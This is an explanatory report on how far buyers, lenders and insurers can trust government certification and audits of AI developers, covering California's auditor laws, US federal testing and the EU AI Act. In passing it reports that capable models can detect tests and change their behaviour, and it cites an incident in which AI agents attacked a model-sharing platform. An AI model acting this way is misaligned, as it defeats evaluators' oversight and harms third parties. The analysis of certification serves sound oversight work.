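# Can customers, lenders and investors rely on government certification of AI developers?

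## What a government certificate for an AI developer is and who relies on it

A government certificate for an AI developer is a public statement, by the state or a body it has approved, that the developer or one of its products meets a stated standard. Such schemes are at an early stage in AI. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and nearly 30 countries support an international statement in favour of independent AI evaluation, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported.

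Suppose a bank's purchasing team is about to connect a developer's AI agent to the bank's systems to read invoices and prepare payments. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The developer shows the team a state-backed safety certificate. The body that examined the developer is the *certifier*. A bank that acts on the certificate is a *relying party*, and so is a lender, investor or insurer that does the same. The team must decide which of its *own checks* to keep, meaning the tests, questions, audits and monitoring that the bank would otherwise carry out or pay for.

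### Why the bank cannot look for itself

The bank can find out some things alone, such as how many mistakes the agent makes on last year's invoices. But it cannot watch the developer's managers decide whether to delay a release, or see who has access to the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model).

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a review of early schemes, distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can identify *credence attributes*, such as whether a system withstands rare attacks, only through repeated observation or at great cost. One bank will see few such attacks, but a certifier can collect evidence from many users. Outsiders cannot identify *Potemkin attributes*, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, without inside information, however long they observe the system.

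The developer could publish more, but it has reasons not to. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for certification, observes that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors. A rival that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. Readers also cannot verify a voluntary disclosure, so the candid firm earns only limited trust. Some details should stay confidential in any case, because they would help an attacker or give away trade secrets.

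More testing by the bank would be of limited help. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. The most capable models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A certifier faces both problems too. Its advantage over the bank is access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and without that access it can add little.

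### Adverse selection and signalling

Economists have studied this kind of ignorance since George Akerlof's paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Akerlof supposes that sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Quality, x, varies evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer would value it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. At a price p, however, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The buyer can expect a car worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody trades.

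This is *adverse selection*, in which the worse sellers come forward most readily when buyers cannot judge quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the model to AI developers and conclude that buyers discount all safety claims alike, so a firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing cannot charge more for its product. The AI market has not shut down, since buyers can judge price, speed and usefulness for themselves, but the model predicts that developers will be rewarded too little for taking care over safety, which buyers cannot judge.

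A certificate might correct this by acting as a signal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described signalling as costly action that better-informed people take to convey what they know credibly. The signal has to cost bad firms more than good ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate brings in $5 million of extra business. A careful developer already keeps the required records and controls, so passing costs it $1 million. A careless developer would have to rebuild its security for $8 million. Only the careful developer applies, so the bank can tell the two apart.

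Suppose a lenient certifier opens and passes the careless developer for $2 million. If buyers treat the two certificates alike, the lenient one is worth $3 million to the careless developer. It adds nothing for the careful developer, which could already pass the strict examination. Adverse selection thus reappears among certificates, because worse firms tend to seek a lenient certificate more eagerly than better firms do. Akerlof made the general point about schools, remarking that employers can use the talents a school certifies only if the school is credible.

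### Who does the examining

The same official-looking certificate can rest on three quite different arrangements.

The state may examine the developer with its own staff. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. A state examiner need not live on the developer's fees. It does need experts, and they are scarce in government: Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. (A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.)

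Alternatively, the state may approve private certifiers and let them examine developers. California will designate competent auditors as *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), though the new laws do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, favour private auditors under public oversight. They expect private firms to keep up with the technology better than most governments can, and they do not want one institution to control all AI oversight.

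The weak point in certification is the contract between the certifier and the developer. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 crash. Banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's doubts could go to a more compliant one. An AI certifier has the same incentive to please its client wherever the developer chooses and pays it. Losses exposed the bad ratings, but bad AI certificates may be harder to expose, because a careless developer can go for years without a visible accident. A certifier could also depend heavily on one or two clients, because there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues see the same dependence on a few large clients behind the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard.

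In the third arrangement, the state only records the developer's own declaration. European product rules allow this for many low-risk goods that carry the CE mark. California's earlier law on frontier AI comes close, since it requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains. Cihon and colleagues rate self-certification low for accuracy because the applicant judges itself. Penalties can discourage false declarations, but they come too late where the first accident could be catastrophic. A bank can take the state's name on such a document as evidence that the developer filed it, but not that anyone checked it.

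Real schemes mix these forms. In Malta's programme for AI systems, which began in 2020, a state authority reviews the application and an accredited auditor then confirms it. No developer had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote about the programme in 2021.

### What a certificate covers, and what it does not promise

A certificate may cover a company or one version of one model. The British Standards Institution, for instance, certifies organisations' AI management systems under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 and has added separate assessments of individual products, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

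A company certificate may show the bank that the developer has sound procedures for incidents and releases, but not whether a forged email could trick this agent into paying a false invoice. A model certificate may show that for the version the certifier tested, but it loses value when the developer changes the model or gives it a new tool. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a conclusion about the whole that rests on one part of it. For example, an auditor can correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model or a badly guarded store of weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat the company as the most important object of an audit. That seems right for a shareholder, but a bank about to connect a particular agent also needs evidence about that agent.

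A licence is permission to operate. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It distinguishes this from voluntary certification, which helps buyers compare products. If every developer on the market must have a licence, having one does not distinguish a developer from its rivals, although the requirement may have kept some dangerous products out. A voluntary certificate can distinguish developers, but its absence is hard to interpret, since a good developer may have chosen not to apply. Some commenters to NTIA objected that licensing would protect large incumbents against new entrants.

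People also learn little from a permission when nobody knows the standard behind it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 opinion essay by a former White House staff member, describes this problem in a US federal testing programme. The government called the programme voluntary, but according to the essay it worked as a licence whose requirements even the administration did not know.

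A *guarantee* is a promise to cover losses. If the agent sends a million dollars to the wrong account, a guarantor pays. A certificate alone leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. People easily confuse the two. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding in financial auditing, where the public has long believed that an audit rules out fraud, although the auditor's task is more modest. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the two lower levels, the only ones they consider feasible in the near term, an auditor may catch honest errors but is less likely to catch deliberate deception.

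### What each relying party wants to learn

Customers, lenders, shareholders and insurers stand to lose different things, and one certificate will rarely serve them equally well.

The bank, as a customer, wants to know whether the agent will behave safely inside the bank's systems and whether the developer will protect the bank's data. Cihon and colleagues distinguish selecting a supplier from monitoring whether the supplier keeps to the agreement. A certificate held on the day of purchase helps the bank with selection, but it helps with monitoring only if the certifier keeps checking the developer afterwards.

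A lender to the developer mainly wants to know whether an accident, a lawsuit or a forced withdrawal of a product could stop repayment, because it earns nothing extra if the developer does very well. Shareholders do share in the gains, so they also want to know whether safety spending will earn a return, for example by opening contracts with regulated industries. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and records opinions, so it cannot show that these investors would pay more for a certified company.

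Insurers need to estimate how often claims will arise and how large they will be. Some exclude AI-related harm altogether because they lack the data to do this, according to Brundage and colleagues, who expect audits to supply it. A certificate that shows only that a developer passed would give an underwriter much less information than the audit report behind it. Insurers can also learn about a client's risk without a certificate, which economists call *screening*. An insurer that offers a much lower premium in exchange for a higher deductible will attract the clients who expect few accidents.

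### How certification fails

Cihon and colleagues identify two ways in which a certificate can mislead all of these readers. One is *symbol-substance decoupling*, in which the certificate does not match the facts. For example, a standard might require a human to approve every large payment that the agent prepares. The developer could write the rule into its manual, pass on the basis of that manual, and still let engineers switch the approval step off. The remedies are repeated assessment and independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of accepting the applicant's documents.

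*Means-ends decoupling* occurs when a developer meets all of a standard's requirements but the standard does not achieve its aim. For example, a bank employee may approve every payment as required, but click through all nine hundred a day without checking them. A stricter audit would only confirm that the employee clicked. Cihon and colleagues trace this failure to criteria that don't account for local circumstances, move the harm elsewhere, or are too rigid to allow a better solution. The bank might detect the problem by watching its own staff at work, which a certifier of the developer is unlikely to do.

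Neither failure is inevitable. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies more often had the required practices in place, and that companies with those practices improved their environmental performance. These are correlations, and part of the difference may come from the kind of firm that seeks the certificate. Some studies found that firms with higher revenues put the standard into practice more fully because they can afford to. AI also changes faster than most of what an environmental auditor inspects, and the tests for it are less mature.

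### Moral hazard and the question of total scrutiny

Even an accurate certificate can lead people to behave in harmful ways. *Moral hazard* occurs when a party takes less care because it does not bear all of the resulting harm. Akerlof distinguished it from adverse selection, which concerns who chooses to take part.

It can affect both the bank and the developer. The bank may check too little, because its clients would bear part of the loss from a bad payment and because the certificate would help it defend the purchase. Brundage and colleagues list this legal protection among the benefits of audits, since a company that adopts an audited system can show that it took reasonable care. The developer may take less care once customers stop asking questions, particularly between examinations. Legal relief for certified developers could strengthen that temptation, and an audit can already help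 reduce liability for AI harms under one of California's new laws.

*Substitution of checks* happens when a relying party, such as a bank, drops its own checks and relies on the certificate instead. This can be reasonable, and it saves money when the certifier does the same work better. Suppose twenty banks each spend two weeks putting similar questions to the same AI agent from outside the company that developed it. If a certifier then spends thirty weeks inside the company and the banks stop, the total falls from forty weeks to thirty. The public may also be better protected, since the banks were largely repeating one another's work. But if each bank also stops testing the agent on its own payment system, nobody does that testing.

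A relying party therefore needs to establish whether the certificate is informative and whether relying on it raises or lowers total scrutiny. How informative it is depends on how much less often deficient developers obtain it than sound ones do. Total scrutiny is the certifier's examination plus the checks that relying parties still make, each weighted by what it can find. Even an informative certificate may result in fewer faults being found if too many customers stop checking for themselves, and a nearly worthless one does little harm if nobody drops a check because of it.

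## Reading what a certificate says and what it leaves out

The bank's purchasing team now has the developer's certificate. Before judging how far to trust it, the team has to work out what it covers, which is rarely clear from the front page. Six questions can help it do so. Some of the answers will be on the certificate, but most will be in the audit report behind it or in the law that created the scheme.

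1. *Who issued it?* The issuer may be a government agency, a private auditor that an agency has approved, or the developer itself. The team should look the issuer up in the agency's own register instead of trusting a logo, and should ask who chose the auditor and who paid.
2. *What did the issuer examine?* Some schemes examine only the auditor. Others examine a company's procedures, or one version of a model with a particular set of tools. If the report covers version 4.1 and the bank is buying version 4.3, the team needs to know what changed in between.
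3. *Against which standard?* A standard may set a pass mark, such as the largest acceptable share of forged emails that trick the agent. It may instead require only that the developer follow its own written rules, in which case a developer with weak rules can pass.
4. *What access did the examiner have?* An examiner who reads documents and tries the public product will find much less than one who can interview staff, search internal logs and test the model with its safeguards switched off. The team should also ask whether the developer refused any request or could edit the findings.
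5. *How long does it hold?* The date on which the examiner stopped collecting evidence matters more than the date of issue. A new model version, a serious incident or the auditor's loss of its approval might end the certificate early, and the team should find out who would then tell the bank.
6. *What is its legal effect?* A certificate may be a permission to sell, a piece of evidence in a lawsuit, a condition of a public contract, or none of these.

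The team should first check what the issuer examined, because this can change where it looks for the rest of the information. If a state has examined only the auditor, as in California, it has made no finding about the developer, and the team needs the auditor's own report.

### California examines the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency, and SB 813 allows the agency to designate auditors with demonstrated expertise as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which speeds up both laws, describes SB 813 as a framework for "certifying" IVOs. The state does certify these auditors, but it does not certify the AI developers they audit. If the bank's developer holds a report from an IVO, the findings are the IVO's,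 and the state has vouched only for the IVO's competence.

Registration is the lower of the two credentials. According to Mondaq, an auditor files its contact details, the laws under which it audits, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. It must display its registration number on advertisements for audits, where a hurried buyer could mistake it for a mark of quality. Registered auditors do have to follow some useful rules. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer during the previous 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation.

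Designation as an IVO requires more. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a pass but doesn't stop a developer from giving next year's contract to a more lenient auditor. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

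### What a California audit would cover

Both laws define a *covered AI audit* as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. Such an audit covers less than safety as a whole, since state law may not regulate, for example, how well an agent resists forged invoices.

An IVO may also assess a model's risks directly, and it need not audit compliance at all. One developer could therefore hold an IVO report on legal compliance while another holds one on a model's dangers. The team would have to read each report's scope to tell them apart.

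Developers' own safety filings also cause confusion. California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, follows an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes. This approach trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify it. In his September order, Newsom asked experts whether the state should require independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so buyers there should also ask whether anyone has checked a filing.

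The standard is also unsettled. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission publish two levels of standards for AI systems. The minimum level concerned compliance with California law, and the advanced level was for systems that substantially exceeded it. A buyer could have asked which level a model had reached. The enacted law has no such levels. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts will help identify standards. Until common standards exist, two designated IVOs could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

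The agency must also let auditors reuse earlier work done to meet substantially similar requirements. Mondaq gives audits under ISO 42001 as an example and adds that someone would have to check for gaps between the old requirements and the new. Reuse saves money, but the bank should ask how old the evidence is and whether it concerns the product on offer.

SB 813 sets no minimum for the access that a developer must give an IVO. Good access can also make an evaluator dependent on the developer. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. This arrangement may have been the only practical way to analyse so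 much material, and it does not prove bias, but a buyer who asked only about fees would not learn of it.

AB 1405 should make some of these weaknesses easier to find. Every report on a covered audit must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the developer kept to its own internal safety standards. The bank should read the limitations first. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute arises.

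SB 813 sets no expiry date for an audit, so the bank will have to set its own. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, taking account of factors such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. The law does not require this report to include audit results, so a bank could use it to learn how an IVO works but not how often the IVO finds a developer deficient.

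### The legal effect in California

The legislature left audits voluntary and disclaimed any endorsement twice. The agency must publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model, and a separate clause applies the same disclaimer to the law as a whole. A developer that advertised its model as "approved by California" based on an IVO's report would misdescribe the scheme.

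If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action. Mondaq considers the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause does not mention the audit's outcome. A developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, and an injured customer could presumably cite the same audit if it had warned of the fault. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises the much stronger protection from liability that early drafts might have given developers of certified models.

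### When California's credentials will exist

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency had until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, but Newsom's order moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027.

Mondaq gives two dates for the auditor registry, 1 May 2027 in one passage and 1 December 2027 in another. December is more likely, because the May deadline in the order itself covers the IVO criteria. The December deadline covers a different part of the Government Code, which Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* identifies as the registry. Unregistered auditors may continue to sell covered audits until the end of 2028.

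The bank can check a developer's claims against these dates. No auditor can hold California's designation before the agency has published its criteria and accepted an application. A developer that claims a review by a "California-designated" auditor before then is either mistaken or misleading its customers.

### What the November recommendations would change

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws by 16 November 2026. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the same day, and the governor released it two days later. Its proposals would change the answers to almost all six questions.

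*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. IVOs would need a licence that the state could revoke. The report also recommends considering a system in which officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. This would be a more direct remedy than any rule about fees for the soft pressure that METR's staff member described.

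UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that IVOs would also receive sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. If an IVO found compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, officials could order the developer to halt the model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order in court. A certificate under such a system would be worth more to the bank because a regulator with the power to act would have seen the evidence behind it, though the bank itself might still see only the outcome.

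The proposals cover only catastrophic risk. According to Jefferson Public Radio, state law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or the activity of an autonomous system. If the bank's agent sent $1 million to a fraudster, the loss would be a thousandth of that threshold. The report's co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. That seems likely for staff and methods, but a bank could not treat a pass on catastrophic risk as evidence of how well a model handles invoices.

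None of this is law. The shutdown power and the mandatory oversight both need legislation, though the governor's press release labels them "NEW", which a quick reader could take to mean they are already in force. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. The report's list also includes mandatory audits, which may take longer.

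A bill in Congress, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would also license IVOs. Its threshold of 10^26 computing operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. This matters for the version problem because a developer could not avoid the threshold by treating a heavily modified model as a small new project.

### Federal testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and set a threshold on it. The National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models cross the threshold and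 designates them *covered frontier models* (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

That designation means the government considers a model unusually capable at cyber tasks, and therefore potentially dangerous. A buyer could easily misread it as a finding that the developer has made the model safe. A model without the designation could still cause harm, since the benchmark does not measure whether an agent follows a customer's payment rules.

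Outsiders will struggle to learn more than the certificate states. Hickok (2026) reports in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order does not require the government to give Congress an unclassified summary, and that the public cannot obtain the criteria or the results through freedom-of-information requests. Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But it also prevents a bank from checking a developer's account of how its model scored.

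The review may also not cover the version the bank buys. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to incremental versions of existing models, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). This is his reading of the policy, and the order contains no such clause. If he is right, a developer could truthfully mention a federal review of one model while selling an updated version that the government had not examined.

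The order's text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but Dean Ball, who wrote the *Hyperdimensional* essay, regards the testing programme as a licence in practice. Ziosi notes that Ball now works at OpenAI, so his employer has an interest. The two positions are compatible because the text limits what agencies can legally demand, while Ball is describing how developers have to behave when they need the government's goodwill. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* also calls the review "voluntary on paper" and suggests that companies with federal contracts may have to take part. The best evidence that the review is voluntary in practice would be a developer that declined it, or released a model over an agency's objection, and suffered no consequences.

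The dispute matters less to the bank than it seems, because even if Ball is right, a model's release would show only that the government did not stop it. The government would decide on grounds that the bank cannot see and that mainly concern national security. The bank should be just as cautious about claims of testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal unit that tests models in cooperation with developers. A developer can truthfully report that CAISI tested its model whatever the tests found, so the bank should ask for the findings.

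### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

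An external auditor's report is better than a company's own word, but the president's signature on the accord does not make that report a government certificate. The bank would have to ask each company which auditor it hired and on what terms. A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Established audit firms would benefit from such rules, so the argument is partly self-interested, but adverse selection among certifiers is a real danger without them.

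### Europe certifies some systems and lets developers assess others

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to ordinary product certification. Before a company can sell an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, the system will have to pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring of individuals, the company does this assessment itself. For some others, including certain biometric systems, it may need a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a member state, to do the assessment.

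The bank should therefore not assume that a CE mark on an AI system means that an outsider examined it. If a notified body did, the answers to the six questions are unusually good. The notified body examines both the provider's quality management and the technical documentation of the particular system. It can demand the training and testing data, and it can get access to the model if other checks prove insufficient. Its certificate lasts for at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Four years is a long time in AI, so whether a certificate stays current depends largely on which changes count as substantial.

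An agent that pays invoices would probably not be high-risk under the Act, in which case the bank would get no such certificate. The general-purpose model inside the agent comes under separate rules. Its developer can sign a code of practice and show that it meets its legal duties by adhering to the code. For the most capable models, the code includes commitments on risk assessment, security and, in some circumstances, independent external evaluation. Signing commits the developer to following the code, but does not mean that a regulator has found that it does so.

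### Certifications in public contracts

Buyers may also see the word "certification" in government purchasing. In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts, according to Alston & Bird. In public contracts, a certification is often a signed statement by the vendor about itself, with penalties if it is false. Such a statement has some value, particularly if the state enforces the penalties, but the vendor may be able to sign it without an independent examination of the product.

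Governments can also disagree about a supplier. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the state's chief information security officer reviews new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, state departments will receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company. A bank that looked at only one government's decision could miss the federal warning or California's reasons for rejecting it.

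No scheme in the table below would have a government declare a frontier developer safe. A European notified body can certify a particular system, California vouches for auditors, and the NSA judges how capable a model is.

| Scheme | Issuer | What the issuer examines | Standard | Access | Duration | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California auditor registration (AB 1405) | State agency | The auditor's filed details | Registration and independence rules | The auditor's filing | Auditor reports material changes within 90 days | From 2029, a condition for selling covered audits |
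| California IVO designation (SB 813) | State agency | The auditor's expertise and independence | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | The auditor's application | Agency can suspend or end it | No endorsement of any AI system |
| Audit by a California IVO | The IVO | Controls for legal compliance, or a model's risks | The IVO's methods, until common standards emerge | No minimum in SB 813 | No expiry date in SB 813 | Voluntary; relevant but not conclusive in court |
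| California's November 2026 recommendations (not law) | Licensed IVO | AI models, from training to deployment | State baseline for catastrophic risk | "Sufficient" access; full findings go to regulators | Continuing assessment | Mandatory if enacted |
| US Executive Order 14409 | NSA | A model's cyber capabilities | Classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release | May not cover minor updates | Voluntary; the text rules out licensing |
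| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | Ask for the audit's scope | Ask which standard the auditor used | Ask for the auditor's terms | Ask when the evidence was collected | Voluntary |
| EU conformity assessment | The provider or a notified body | One high-risk AI system | Requirements of the AI Act | Notified body can demand documents, data and sometimes the model | Notified body's certificate lasts up to four or five years | Condition for sale in the EU |
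| EU code of practice | The developer, by signing | No examination needed to sign | Commitments in the code | External evaluation in some circumstances | Ask whether the developer still adheres | A way to demonstrate compliance |

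## Estimating how much a certificate tells the reader

Once the bank's team knows what the developer's certificate covers, it has to decide how far the certificate should change its opinion of the developer. To do that, the team needs to compare how often sound developers obtain the certificate with how often deficient ones do (the *false-pass rate*).

"Deficient" here means falling short of what the reader needs. The same certificate can therefore have a low false-pass rate for a regulator worried about cyberattacks and a very high one for a bank worried about forged invoices.

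### Bayes' rule for a certificate

*Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let d be the share of developers that are deficient, f the false-pass rate, and s the share of sound developers that hold the certificate. Deficient developers with a certificate make up d × f of all developers, and sound developers with a certificate make up (1 − d) × s. To find the probability that a certified developer is deficient, divide the first group by the two groups together:

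P(deficient, given a certificate) = (d × f) / (d × f + (1 − d) × s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of 1,000 developers are deficient. If 95% of the 900 sound developers pass, 855 of them hold the certificate. The table shows how the result changes with the false-pass rate.

| False-pass rate | Deficient developers with a certificate | All developers with a certificate | Chance that a certified developer is deficient |
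|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 885 | 3.4% |
| 80% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 950 | 10% |

Before seeing any certificate, the bank would have put the chance that the developer is deficient at 10%. With a false-pass rate of 30%, a certificate cuts that chance by about two-thirds. At 80%, the certifier still turns away one deficient developer in five, but the bank learns very little. At 95%, it learns nothing, because deficient developers pass as often as sound ones. How much the bank learns depends on the ratio of f, the false-pass rate, to s, the rate at which sound developers pass. A certifier that failed half of all applicants at random would look strict, but the bank would learn nothing from its certificates.

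A certificate that every developer holds, such as a compulsory licence, does not help a reader rank them, because f and s are both 100% and the formula gives the original 10%. If careless developers have improved because they expect an examination, d is lower.

The chance that a certified developer is deficient depends heavily on the share of all developers that are deficient. If that share were 40% instead of 10%, a certificate with a 30% false-pass rate would leave a 17% chance that its holder was deficient. That is a higher risk than choosing a developer at random in a market where 10% are deficient.

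### When worse firms apply more often

A certifier cannot simply count its false passes, because it would have refused any applicant it knew to be deficient. The share of certificate holders that are deficient also depends on who applies. Suppose an examination passes 95% of sound applicants and 60% of deficient ones, and that all 100 deficient developers apply but only half of the 900 sound ones do. About 428 sound developers and 60 deficient ones then hold the certificate, so 12% of holders are deficient, compared with 10% of all developers. Because of this adverse selection, holding the certificate is slight evidence that a developer is deficient, even though the examination favours sound applicants.

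Something like this happened with privacy seals on websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million of the most popular sites. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited each site automatically. The software gave every web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

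Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. In Bayes' rule, this means untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and in a comparison limited to sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

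A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, but the sample was too small for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. The extra work led to a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The refusal rate is limited evidence of good screening. With the invented figures from the table, a certifier that refused 12% of applicants would be catching three-quarters of the deficient ones, but one that refused 12% at random could report the same rate. TRUSTe's record after certification was also thin, since Edelman found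 reports of only two revoked certificates in ten years.

The study calls for caution because SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not directly forbid, and because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study also doesn't show that the seal made any site worse, but the correlation is enough for a user deciding whether to trust a site.

Edelman also asked why a seal like this survived. One possible answer is that users learn slowly. The first sites to join were reputable, and later ones benefited from that reputation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour because nobody had tested them at the time. An AI scheme could decline in the same way if careful developers join first and buyers form their opinion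 of it at that stage. AI developers' customers include professional buyers who can ask for the audit report, which should help them notice a decline sooner than people browsing the web.

### What makes a certificate worth having

The condition that a signal must cost bad applicants more than good ones comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker skips the education if 2 − y is less than 1, so y must be above 1. The more productive worker gets it if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, so y must be below 2. A requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, whereas everyone would meet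 a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

Within that range, raising the requirement makes the better workers spend more without giving the employer any new information. An expensive certificate is therefore not necessarily informative. For example, a careful AI developer spends about as much on a long questionnaire as a careless one does.

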